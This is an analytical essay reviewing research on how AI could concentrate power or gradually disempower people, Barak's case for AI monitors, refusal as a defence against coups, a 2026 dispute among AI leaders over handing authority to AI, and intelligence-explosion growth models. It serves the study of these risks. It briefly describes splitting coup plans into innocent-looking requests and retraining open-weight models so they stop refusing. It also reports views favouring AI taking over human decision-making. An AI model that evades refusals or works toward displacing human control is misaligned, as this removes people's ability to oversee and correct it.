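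AI companies could also gain political power without using force. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, big technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic. A country that ran its hospitals and benefits offices on one company's models would find such a threat very hard to resist.

### Governments that no longer need their people

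A government could stop serving its people without anyone plotting against them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people largely because it pays. Suppose a child's education costs the government $150,000 and adds $500,000 to her lifetime earnings. With a tax rate of 40%, the government gets back $200,000 and gains $50,000. If competition from AI cuts the extra earnings to $200,000, it gets back only $80,000 and loses $70,000. A government that cared only about revenue would close schools and spend the money on data centres.

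Parents might still want human teachers, but that wouldn't help the teachers if nobody had a reason to fund the schools. Companies that no longer needed engineers would have no reason to offer them good pay or family leave. Drago and Laine also expect competition between countries to discourage generosity, because a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that didn't.

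Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue needs only enough workers to get the oil to a port, so it has little financial reason to educate the rest. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

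Norway is the obvious counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the best off in the world. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. This fits a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

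A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the online forum LessWrong rightly objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways to prove anything about institutions. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a better comparison, by Eibl and Hertog, of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman dropped from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they dropped from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

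Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, some of them back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals had not made them more autocratic. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from around 1980, after governments had taken control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends heavily on who collects the money. AI profits that went to private shareholders would not free a government from relying on ordinary taxpayers the way a state oil company does, though heavy taxes on those profits might.

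Governments also serve people who bring in no money. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners because pensioners vote. The argument therefore applies much better to autocracies than to democracies. Drago and Laine more or less agree, since they think escaping the curse probably requires democracy. They don't expect the threat of revolt to protect people in autocracies for long, because a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could detect and defeat an uprising.

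### Owners who no longer steer

In both arguments so far, people remain in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that power could instead pass to the AI systems themselves, even without a sudden jump in their abilities or any attempt by them to take over.

People keep the economy, the state and culture working roughly in their interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without human labour and thought. Companies mostly make what people want because people do most of the buying, with money they earn by working. Even brutal regimes have collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs. Every society so far has depended on people in this way, so the influence it gives them is easy to overlook.

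Competition would then push people out of jobs and decisions. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments in seconds would outcompete one whose managers read every proposal, and investors would move their money to the faster firm. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AI. Young people would stop training for work they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer people able to do that work or check how AI does it. Companies made rich by AI can spend money on politics and the media to keep the process going. In the milder outcome, people stay fairly rich but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy grows.

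The owners of AI may not keep control of it, because legal ownership doesn't guarantee that they can oversee what it does. Suppose an investor has formal control of a company whose AI agents make 100,000 decisions a day. If she spends a minute on each decision she checks, she can check 480 in an eight-hour day. A random sample of that size has a 99% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects one decision in a hundred, but less than a 0.5% chance of including the single contract that will ruin her. She can have another AI system look for that contract, but then she depends on that system, and she may not recognise a bad contract even when she sees it.

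People can delegate decisions without losing control. Most shareholders already leave decisions to managers they have never met, and still receive their dividends. If the AI systems did what the investor wanted and she could dismiss them, they might serve her better than people do. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because anyone who gave up profit or speed for other goals would still lose out to competitors.

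That reply holds only if competition is fierce. A company with no serious rivals could slow down and check what its AI was doing, so the more completely one group controls AI, the less pressure it is under to hand decisions over to it. To some extent, then, concentrated control and gradual disempowerment are alternatives, though rivalry between countries could still create that pressure. Owners also can't easily be sure that an AI system does what they want. Another objection to *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong was that it seems to assume AI will become good enough to do every job yet remain harmless.

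### Barak on democracy and oversight

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI but speaks only for himself, thinks voters would stop the worst economic outcomes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) considers the fear of a "permanent underclass", in which AI makes human labour worthless and nobody can rise by working. Barak notes that many economists doubt this is plausible, and he believes it is untenable anyway as long as democracy lasts. Few politicians in either American party are devoted to free markets on principle, and dislike of AI is one of the rare things voters in both parties share. If AI hurt most voters, the government would have to respond, though Barak expects better policies if it prepares than if it reacts to a backlash.

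He worries more that the democracy might not last. AI systems that a government ordered to go after its opponents would not leak, resign or blow the whistle, and he has called this danger a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", after the American tax authority. The laws that limit government power were not written for AI that can identify anonymous people, watch whole populations and make high-stakes decisions about them automatically. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may not be able to keep up with it. A few people with access to the best models could gain a large advantage over everyone else.

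Some developers hope to prevent a power grab by giving AI models a good character, so that the models would refuse to take part. Barak thinks character matters but that relying on it "is doomed to fail". He values what Edward Snowden revealed about American surveillance in 2013, but he doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own judgement, and he thinks it undemocratic for companies to build one. A model on a classified network also has only the information its users give it, so it often can't tell a crime from a lawful operation, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Armies need systems that follow clear rules, so they will press for models that refuse less.

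His alternative is to give overseers AI. An AI monitor can read every document, so officials can't hide wrongdoing in paperwork. Its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so it is safer to show it secrets. Barak wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models of their own. He also wants the democratic process, not AI companies, to decide how governments may use AI.

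The example of pensioners supports Barak's view of inequality, but a major weakness in that view is that only citizens can vote. If American companies earn most of the profits from AI, a Kenyan who loses her job cannot vote for a share of them, as an American could. The argument is also weaker for slow changes than for sudden ones, because democracies have tolerated rising inequality for decades when most people's incomes were not falling.

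His monitors have a weakness too, since they only work if somebody acts on what they find. An inspector whose AI uncovers an illegal surveillance programme still needs a court or parliament to stop it, and a leader who has replaced the police with obedient machines may ignore both.

### The case for models that refuse

Anthropic relies partly on its models refusing to help with illegitimate seizures of power. In Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, the company notes that such seizures have historically needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

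Barak's sharpest objection does not really apply to refusing, which is much more modest than leaking. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd has not taken over the government. Refusal also works immediately, which matters because a coup may take days and an investigation takes months. The similarity between copies of a model makes AI dangerous in a plotter's hands, but it also makes refusal more effective. If a model reliably refuses to help with a coup, all 1,000 copies refuse, and the plotter has to go back to recruiting people.

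His point about context is harder to answer. A plotter can split a plan into requests that look innocent, such as one for a list of officers' addresses or a schedule for moving troops. A model that refuses these will also refuse ordinary military work, perhaps during a war. Refusals offer no protection against someone who trains his own model or retrains an open-weight model not to refuse.

Refusal therefore protects best against customers and junior insiders, and least against the heads of AI companies and governments, whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most. Only outside checks on training can guard against those leaders. Barak is right that refusal shouldn't be the main defence, but his arguments don't justify leaving it out. A narrow rule against helping to cancel an election or arrest judges without legal authority would provide much of the predictability he wants.

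### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides into disaster while hardly anyone resists. He examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. He says both lack worked-out social mechanisms, by which he means recurring processes that explain how people and institutions respond to a technology.

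Organised resistance is the most important of these. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička points out that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He can imagine a bloc of people whose living depends on AI opposing another that has lost jobs or independence to it. Countries would also differ, since the European Union's labour protections might absorb some of the shock, while China's Communist Party could control both the technology and what people hear about it.

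His criticism most weakens the argument for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, which is plausible for one firm among many but much less so for a national law that binds every firm. There is already resistance to build on. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But people can vote against a data centre and still ask a chatbot which treatment to choose or whom to hire, and they won't protest against handing over these decisions if they don't notice they are doing it.

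This criticism applies less to Drago and Laine, because they discuss revolt and differences between political systems. But they assume that a government will have its surveillance and drones in place before its people organise, and they give no strong reason to think this would happen everywhere.

A coup involves conflict from the start, so the criticism applies mostly to the years beforehand. Officials and soldiers would probably see their replacements coming. They could refuse to cooperate while they were still needed, as German officials did in 1920, or demand laws that keep people in key posts.

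Jedlička has shown that a smooth decline is unlikely, but not that people would keep their power. He admits that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect and that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and he doesn't claim to predict which mechanism would prove stronger. He calls the larger possibility a "social singularity", a point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI causes enough upheaval to change how AI develops, or stop it.

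### The November 2026 dispute

In the autumn of 2026, AI company leaders began to argue in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged his audience to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the replacement is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November as his own opinion.

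Some anecdotal evidence supports him. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. The employee said this was not his "preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". He said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer to cure cancer in exchange for all control over the future.

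Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) did in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue, much as in the case for self-driving cars, that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.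 An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei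 says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Axios stood by its report. The two accounts are compatible, since some employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, but most of those remarks concern particular tasks or jobs and fit the distinction he now draws. The leaders also had commercial reasons to exaggerate their differences, as Anthropic had gone public a week earlier and voters dislike AI. Altman says that people must stay in control as AI becomes more capable, which Castro notes is close to Amodei's own position.

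Amodei's distinction is hard to apply because many delegated tasks can together amount to governing. Deciding whether one applicant qualifies for disability benefits is a task, but a system that decided a million such cases a year, with no official who could redo the work, would be doing a good part of governing. A legislature could pass every rule and still have little idea how the system applied them. Gradual disempowerment would happen this way, through a series of sensible delegations, without anyone having to propose giving up control. Amodei does accept a limit for AI research, where he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models with full autonomy, but he hasn't said where the limit should be. Wang's and Altman's statements reject a handover of society, but they don't help decide who should rule on the benefit claims either.

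## The mathematics of an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

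Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because an intelligence explosion doesn't have to follow even if every machine designs a better one. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of design ability and builds one that scores 110. That machine builds one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 120. Progress would also soon become very slow if each machine were 10% better than the last but took twice as long to design.

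Good therefore also needed the premise that each improvement makes the next one easy enough, which he did not prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth", and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation of AI need not shorten the next.

### The growth equation

Most attempts to state the missing premise exactly start from one equation:

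dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the growth exponent. When capability doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast. But the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last one. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Capability after 3 years | Capability after 10 years |
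|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 5 times the start | 26 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 68 times | Infinite after 3.4 years |

When r is 0.5, better AI speeds up research, and capability rises by more each year than the year before. But each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. When r is zero, capability rises by the same amount every year, and when r is below zero, the yearly gains shrink.

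When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, the total time is the first doubling time divided by one minus that fraction. For r = 1.5 and a first doubling time of 12 months, the fraction is about 0.71, so the total is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or roughly 41 months. On a graph, capability rises towards a vertical line at that date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity.

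### Where the exponent comes from

The equation gives no reason for r to have one value rather than another. For that, modellers borrow from the economics of innovation, and in particular from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers get only about 1.5 times as much done. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The larger it is, the more each advance lowers the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

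With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, growth keeps slowing, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. If their number rises by 4% a year, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, technology's growth rate settles at 4% × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 6% a year. Better technology doesn't directly create more researchers, so the feedback loop is incomplete.

AI that does the research closes it. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that several recent models share. Let C be the compute available for research, and let A be the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute provides. Then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

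dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δC^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and this equation reduces to the growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers from each gain in efficiency speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. A software intelligence explosion is one that meets this condition through better algorithms alone.

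### Two cases on either side of the threshold

Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency first doubles in 12 months. The doubling provides twice as many AI researchers, which by itself would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52. But new ideas also become harder to find. If β is 0.4, this multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76. Together, the two effects make growth about 15% faster, so the next doubling takes about 10.4 months. If β is 0.7, the added difficulty outweighs the extra researchers, and the next doubling takes about 12.9 months.

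| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 87% | 107% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 22 months |
| Time for a 1,024-fold gain | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |
| Date at which efficiency becomes infinite | 7.7 years | Never |

The 7.7 years come from the same calculation as before, 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), which gives about 93 months when the fraction isn't rounded. Even the slower case gives a thousandfold gain in under 14 years. Over a decade, a fast starting pace can matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

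The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on. The first three doublings take 32 months when β is 0.4 and 39 months when it is 0.7, a difference that delays and noisy measurements could easily hide. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive how much evidence would be enough to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. If progress came in steps of 1% and β were 0.4, their formula would require about 200 steps for an error rate of 5%, by which time efficiency would have risen about sevenfold. The formula assumes an observer who sees every improvement and knows when it arrived.

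The letter r also causes confusion. Li and colleagues use it for λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the case where β is 0.4, that ratio is 1.5, while the growth exponent is 1.2. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the threshold is the same, but a given value implies very different speeds depending on which of the two it measures. If the exponent is 3, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last, so efficiency becomes infinite after 16 months if the first doubling takes 12. If the ratio is 3 and λ is 0.6, then β is 0.2, and the same calculation gives just over four years.

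The result also depends on what "doubling time" means. With λ − β at 0.39, Li and colleagues put the time to infinity at 19 months if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is only how long a doubling would take at the initial growth rate, the time to infinity is under 17 months, because growth speeds up before the first doubling is complete.

### A model with a ceiling

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible once AI could do all the work of AI research. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and added two things to the growth equation.

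Research takes experiments as well as thought. Davidson and Houlden give labour a weight α (alpha) and hold the compute for experiments fixed, which changes the growth exponent to 1 + αλ − β. Their central value for α is 0.5. In the case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, that lowers the exponent from 1.2 to 0.9, which is too low for an explosion. With their own central value for β, 0.25, the exponent is 1.05. Growth is then slightly faster than exponential, and each doubling takes 97% as long as the last.

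The other addition is a limit on how good software can become. In the central case, the ratio αλ/β starts at 1.2, falls by the same amount with every doubling, and reaches zero at the limit. It therefore drops below 1 after the first sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

Because all these numbers are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with randomly drawn values. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. The chance of more than ten years rose to 32% in a version where AI's help builds up gradually, but that version also used more favourable assumptions about the ratio and the ceiling.

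Much of the 60% comes from an initial speed-up rather than from compounding. Davidson and Houlden assume that the new AI makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast from the outset, with a median of 8. A year at the median pace would produce eight years of software progress, which they count as four years of overall progress because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. The median speed-up could therefore produce more than three years of overall progress in one year without any further acceleration.

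The evidence for the jump is thin. It includes a survey of five researchers, interviews with researchers for *AI 2027*, and a simple economic model. A reader of the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, worried that others would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The model is still useful for distinguishing a large one-off speed-up from growth that keeps accelerating, because people often conflate the two when they talk about an explosion.

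### Why the length of each round matters

All these equations treat progress as continuous, as if a better algorithm immediately improved the AI that looks for the next one. In practice, a developer has to design, train, test and deploy a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and his main result is that growth can't become infinite unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

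Suppose every round of improvement takes six months and squares capability, from 2 to 4, then to 16, then to 256. After five years, or ten rounds, capability is a number with 309 digits. This growth is far faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite because there have been only ten rounds, each with a finite gain. The same reasoning applies whenever rounds have a minimum length. If each round takes at least a week, only about 52 fit into a year, however large the gains are.

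An intelligence explosion can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. Even if the time per round approaches zero, they may not fit. For example, each round could take 12 months divided by its number, so that the first takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 4. The thousandth round then takes less than nine hours, but ten rounds take 35 months in total, a hundred take 62 and a thousand take 90, and the total keeps rising without limit. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take 24 months.

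Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. Capability must also rise without limit, unlike that of the machines stuck below 120. He proves that growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if both conditions hold. Adding a single point per round is therefore sufficient if the rounds shrink fast enough, while even enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

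Infinite growth in this sense need not be fast, as two of Ord's examples show when the first round takes 12 months and capability starts at 1:

- Each round takes 12 months divided by its number, n, and multiplies capability by 2 raised to its current level. After 25 months, capability has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite.
- Each round takes 12 months divided by n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability does become infinite, but only after about 100 years, and it takes 63 years just to reach 100.

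Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a continuous equation in which better AI helps research only after a delay. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time. Growth can still be very fast, though. With λ/β at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the number of digits in A eventually grows by about half every six months.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

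Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion driven by shrinking generation times in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they are trying to double. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

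Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, so computers would be infinitely fast after four years. This pattern corresponds to a growth exponent of 2.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, because somebody has to make the new chips. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but every later one takes a month, so growth becomes exponential again, though very fast. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

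Ord thinks progress in a real explosion could well begin at the pace set by human researchers, speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Some rounds can already take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. But this changes only a small part of the system, and its benefits would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

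Davidson and Houlden tested part of this problem. In a variant of their model, training runs must become twice as fast whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and developers give up some of their other gains to achieve this. The results barely changed. However, the variant sets no minimum length for a training run, and in Ord's analysis such a minimum would prevent infinite growth.

A rising growth rate doesn't show that capability is on course to become infinite in a finite time. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

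### Why nobody expects infinity

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It had a reasonable basis, because larger populations had long grown faster. But birth rates fell in the second half of the twentieth century, and this relationship broke down decades before the predicted date.

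Ord isn't sure that anyone who models AI believes capability will really become infinite. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) wrote that infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid as the predicted date approaches. His own model put the "infinity point" about 11 years after AI matched the computer science community, with spending of $10 million a year, but he expected a scientific community at least 100 times as productive by then. A vertical asymptote is best read as the latest date by which something outside the equation, such as limited compute, must have slowed growth.

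The form of the equation also makes infinity look more likely than it is. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, but not when it depends on a power of A, because every exponent above 1 then leads to an asymptote. Suppose instead that A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = kA log A, and A eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at all times.

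Even someone who took the date literally could not know it precisely. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random instead of in a smooth stream. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, if each doubling came from a single breakthrough, the average date would still be 7.7 years away, but with a standard deviation of about two years. If progress came in steps of 1%, the standard deviation would be only about three months. In both cases the standard deviation stays a constant fraction of the time remaining, so waiting doesn't make the forecast proportionally better.

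Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even though it wouldn't change the shape of the growth curve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the last hundred years of history happening in ten. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI could bring about changes at that pace with a growth exponent of 1 or less, if the initial jump were large enough.

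### More copies or smarter ones

In the equation L = CA, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many copies of the same AI. It does not make the AI more intelligent, which is what Good was writing about. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same criticism of the standard models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that A should in principle cover gains in both efficiency and intelligence, but then sets the problem aside.

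The difference matters because one exceptional mathematician may do work that no number of average ones could. Ord considers the efficiency model roughly a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that fewer, smarter systems will often achieve far more than extra copies of the old ones. This is a good reason to think the equation leaves out a source of growth, but the equation is a lower bound only if the values of λ and β are right.

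Davidson and Houlden try to include gains in intelligence by converting them into an equivalent number of copies. If a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of old models would, they count that as one doubling of software. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of training is worth about two doublings of software, because developers can use it to train a better model. They based that estimate on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Neither is strong evidence about AI smarter than any person. The conversion also assumes that enough copies of an old model could always do what a smarter one does.

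Even if efficiency became infinite, AI might not surpass people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that, with current methods, unlimited compute would be enough for work whose results nobody can reliably score.

Measuring intelligence directly raises a different problem, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means the stronger player's odds are about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. If an explosion is defined as growth faster than exponential, the same progress can qualify on one reasonable scale but not on another. Infinite growth depends less on the scale, because if a number becomes infinite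 at some date, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system that fails once in 1,000 tasks completes 99.9% of them. If it stopped failing, the average number of tasks between failures would become infinite, but its success rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could do the kinds of tasks METR tests, however long they were. It wouldn't show that AI could learn as efficiently as a person or think of something new.

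## What could stop AI from accelerating its own progress

In the simplest models of an intelligence explosion, research labour is the only input, and AI supplies more and more of it. Real AI research also needs compute for experiments. Some of the work is beyond today's AI, and some takes months however clever the researcher is. Good ideas may also get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. Some of these obstacles would prevent an acceleration from starting, while others would only end it after it had begun.

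### Too little compute for experiments

Researchers usually test an idea for better AI by training a model, which takes compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI is expert at this work, one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if the AI takes about as much compute to run as it does today. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If that number rises a thousandfold and the compute for experiments doesn't, many of the new researchers could have to wait for compute to test their ideas.

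How much this matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between compute for experiments and research labour. If σ is high, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, because researchers choose them better or run them at a smaller scale. The usual formula for total research effort, F, is

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose both weights are 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and K stays there while L grows. If σ is below 1, L has a negative exponent, so the labour term shrinks towards zero. Research effort then approaches 0.5^(σ/(σ − 1)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, research effort has no upper limit.

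| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

The limit also depends on the weights. If compute's weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the limit at σ = 0.8 drops from 16 to about 4. Duplicated work reduces the gain further. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, 16 times the effort makes progress 5.3 times as fast. But the limit is proportional to compute, so a company that doubles its compute for experiments doubles the limit.

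Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per employee, σ is high. In the baseline model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, so σ is about 2.6 and compute and labour are good substitutes.

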